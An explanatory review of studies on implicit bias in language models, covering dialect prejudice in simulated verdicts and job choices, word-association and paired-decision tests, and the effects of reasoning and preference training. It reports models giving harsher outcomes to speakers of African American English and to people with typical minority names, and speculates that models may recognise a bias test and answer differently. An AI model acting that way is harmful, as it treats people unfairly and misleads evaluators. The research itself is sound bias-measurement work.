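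The researchers also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In a second version, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models chose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

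The conviction rates themselves mean little, because a model that convicts 62% of people because of an irrelevant tweet isn't reasoning about guilt, and no court would put the question this way. The gap between the rates is more informative. The translated tweets have the same meaning and differ only in dialect, so the model is treating speakers of one dialect worse, whether or not one calls that hostility.

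### What human feedback changed

To see the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 to 2, and measured the strength of the stereotypes, where zero means no association.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, group named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
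| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength, group named | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both changes for the named group were statistically significant, unlike those for the dialect. The difference in favourability between the two conditions grew from 1.37 to 2.08, almost entirely because the model became more positive about the named group. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap, but their results don't show that the feedback made the covert prejudice worse.

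This comparison used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than human feedback. Making models larger had a similar effect. Larger models predicted African American English better and showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group, but more prejudice against the dialect.

The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the figures are historical.

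### Word lists and paired choices

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied stereotypes about many more groups. They started with GPT-4, which did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to single out a person, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time.

They then adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the original, people sort words by pressing one of two keys, and researchers measure whether they are faster when, say, "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words. For a language model, Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with choices. The prompt contains a list of words, and the model writes one of two group labels after each. The score is

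bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1.

Here a and b are the two labels, A and B are the sets of words that a stereotype links to them, and N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model labeled a. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall bias, and −1 means every choice went against it.

In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven of 14 school subjects "girl" and the other seven "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were humanities or arts and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When GPT-4 labelled 16 words "white" or "black", it gave "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

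In their second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then gave each of them one of two roles. For example, GPT-4 described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the marginalised group, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models in spring 2024, and newer models have since replaced all eight. Average word scores were 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.39 for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and 0.23 for GPT-3.5. The three Llama 2 models ranged from 0.03 for the smallest to 0.25 for the largest, and Alpaca, a small model, scored 0.12. Every model made biased decisions, and the share that went against the marginalised group ranged from 60% for Alpaca to 72% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Race produced the highest word scores,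 followed by gender, health and religion.

The next table gives averages over the eight models for some of the 21 stereotypes, from the supplement that Bai and colleagues published.

| Stereotype | Word score | Decisions against the group |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark" and "light" skin | 0.78 | 53.9% |
| "Black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.71 | 63.5% |
| Disability | 0.63 | 64.6% |
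| Age | 0.42 | 70.0% |
| Women and careers | 0.36 | 74.4% |
| Women and science | 0.30 | 66.7% |
| Islam | 0.20 | 60.5% |
| Typical Black names | −0.03 | 72.2% |
| Typical Asian names | −0.03 | 78.3% |
| Sexual orientation | −0.12 | 42.9% |

The main paper reports bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes on both tests, but these tables show it for 15 on the word test and 16 on the decision test.

Four of the eight models refused to make any decision that matched "Black" and "White" people with pleasant and unpleasant words. Yet every model made decisions about people with typical Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab names, and those decisions were among the most biased. Post-training seems to have taught the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race openly, much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 praised African Americans when the group was named. An output filter wouldn't have helped either, because when the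 researchers ran GPT-4's decisions through a moderation tool, it flagged decisions for only one stereotype, and only about 3% of those.

### What a word association can show

Psychologists have argued for decades about what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. Apsel and Jones (2026) summarise the dispute in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. Researchers traditionally interpreted the scores as unconscious attitudes that people won't or can't express. Over the last decade, it has become more common to think the scores reflect how often people have encountered two ideas together, whatever they believe.

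This second view fits language models well, since they learn from which words occur together. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, point out that African American names appear near negative words more often than European American names do. So do some words that have nothing to do with people, such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but often comes before words like "damage". When Apsel and Jones replaced group labels with such words, models tended to match them with unpleasant terms. A high score can't by itself be evidence of hostility to a group, because models also score high on words like "cause", where hostility isn't a plausible explanation.

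The highest scores in Bai and colleagues' study are particularly open to this objection because "dark" and "black" have many negative uses unrelated to race. The word scores also fell to about zero when the labels were names, though the names may have been too weak a cue. One of the typical Black surnames was Johnson, which is also common among white Americans.

Bai and colleagues note that a model with no associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. Knowing that people link science with boys is an ability, like knowing how to write an insult. A prejudiced disposition would appear in how the model uses that knowledge, which makes the decision tests more important.

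Word scores are a poor guide to decisions. Across the 21 stereotypes in the supplement, the correlation between the average word score and the average decision score is about −0.1, so a stereotype with a high word score was no more likely to affect decisions. Bai and colleagues did find a link when GPT-4 completed both tests in a single prompt. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each additional point in the word score. But the word list GPT-4 had just written was still in its input when it made the decision, so it may simply have continued the pattern in that list.

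### Forced choices and real decisions

The decision tests, including those by Hofmann and colleagues on jobs and verdicts, avoid the objection that an association isn't an action. But they force the model to make a choice that a user might never ask for. If it must give the management workshop to either Ben or Julia, even a very slight preference can decide every case.

GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It agreed in 91% of cases that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. This suggests that the paired results exaggerate the bias a woman would meet when asking for advice about her own studies. They may be a better guide to hiring, where two candidates compete for one post. The paired tasks also closely matched the stereotypes in the word test, so Bai and colleagues caution that the tasks may not represent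 ordinary use.

### Repeats on newer models

Apsel and Jones, in a study published in February 2026, repeated the word test on the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the table below, the first column of scores is the average of Bai and colleagues' results for the same 15 stereotypes.

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model, no reasoning | Newer model, reasoning |
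|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.55 (GPT-4) | 0.41 (GPT-4.1) | 0.13 (o3) |
| Anthropic | 0.58 (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.59 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.18 (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Google | not tested | 0.52 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.49 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Meta | 0.34 (Llama 2 70B) | 0.46 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Without reasoning, the newer models were not clearly better than the old ones. With reasoning, the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models fell by more than two-thirds, while those of the other two hardly changed. The Anthropic result is the clearest test of reasoning's effect, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI they had to compare two different models, and for Llama they could only add an instruction to think step by step.

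Reasoning didn't reduce the associations of neutral words like "cause" in any model. If it had only made the models rely less on which words occur together, those associations should have weakened too. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead lets a model apply values it learned in training, which include avoiding stereotypes about people but don't cover words like "cause". On this account, the model keeps the stereotyped association but is less likely to act on it. The models could also have recognised a bias test and answered accordingly, in which case the lower bias scores might not carry over to decisions, which Apsel and Jones didn't test.

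Other recent results show less progress. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test in medical settings and reported an average score of 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. The larger models, DeepSeek-Chat (0.47) and ChatGPT-4o (0.45), scored higher than the very small Qwen3-0.6B (0.22). Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the result from a single word list is weak evidence about a model.

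### Does preference training help?

The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) concludes that preference training reduces explicit bias but has a "disappointingly limited" effect on implicit bias. Lin and Li rely partly on Hofmann and colleagues, whose evidence on this point is the small comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which they say found that implicit bias stayed fairly stable as alignment training continued. All eight models in Bai and colleagues' main results had already had preference training, so those results show that bias can survive the training but not whether the training reduced it.

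In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without alignment training and found that the training increased implicit bias in word association tasks. In ambiguous contexts, the trained models were less likely than the untrained ones to represent race in their early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's safeguards don't activate when it doesn't represent race. Hofmann and Bai are also authors of this paper, so it isn't independent confirmation of their earlier work.

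The finding also makes the word test harder to interpret. If a trained model reads "black" in a word list as a colour, pairing it with "awful" may be weak evidence of prejudice against Black people. The explanation works better for the refusals, where open mentions of race made models cautious and names did not.

Some evidence suggests that post-training helps. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some post-trained models did. This test measures what a model openly writes about groups, so the result is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that human feedback improved only overt stereotypes.

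There is fairly good evidence that preference training leaves implicit bias in place in the models of 2022 to 2024, but much less evidence that it makes the bias worse. Apsel and Jones's results also show that a post-trained model can score low, at least on the word test and with reasoning switched on.

### Why raters would miss it

Hofmann and colleagues trace dialect prejudice to the original training text, which includes mocking imitations of African American English. Developers know about open racism and remove much of it with data filters and human feedback, but they have had no comparable measures against covert prejudice. Word filters may make the problem worse because they delete many pages that speakers of the dialect wrote themselves.

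Preference training is also limited because a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. Suppose 200 equally qualified people ask a model for career advice, 100 in standard English and 100 in African American English. The model suggests management to 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second. Each reply is polite and reasonable. A rater who sees two possible replies to one person can't notice the 20-point gap, which appears only when replies to different people are compared. The DPO loss doesn't penalize the gap either, because none of its terms makes that comparison.

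Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training might amplify bias in paired decisions because raters also make relative judgements. This explanation seems less likely, since raters compare two pieces of text, not two people.

A more direct remedy would be to train the model on pairs of prompts that say the same thing in both dialects and penalise any difference in its recommendations. Hofmann and colleagues note that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. A model trained this way might learn to be fair only on prompts that resemble the training pairs, so developers would also need to test it with dialects and names left out of the training.
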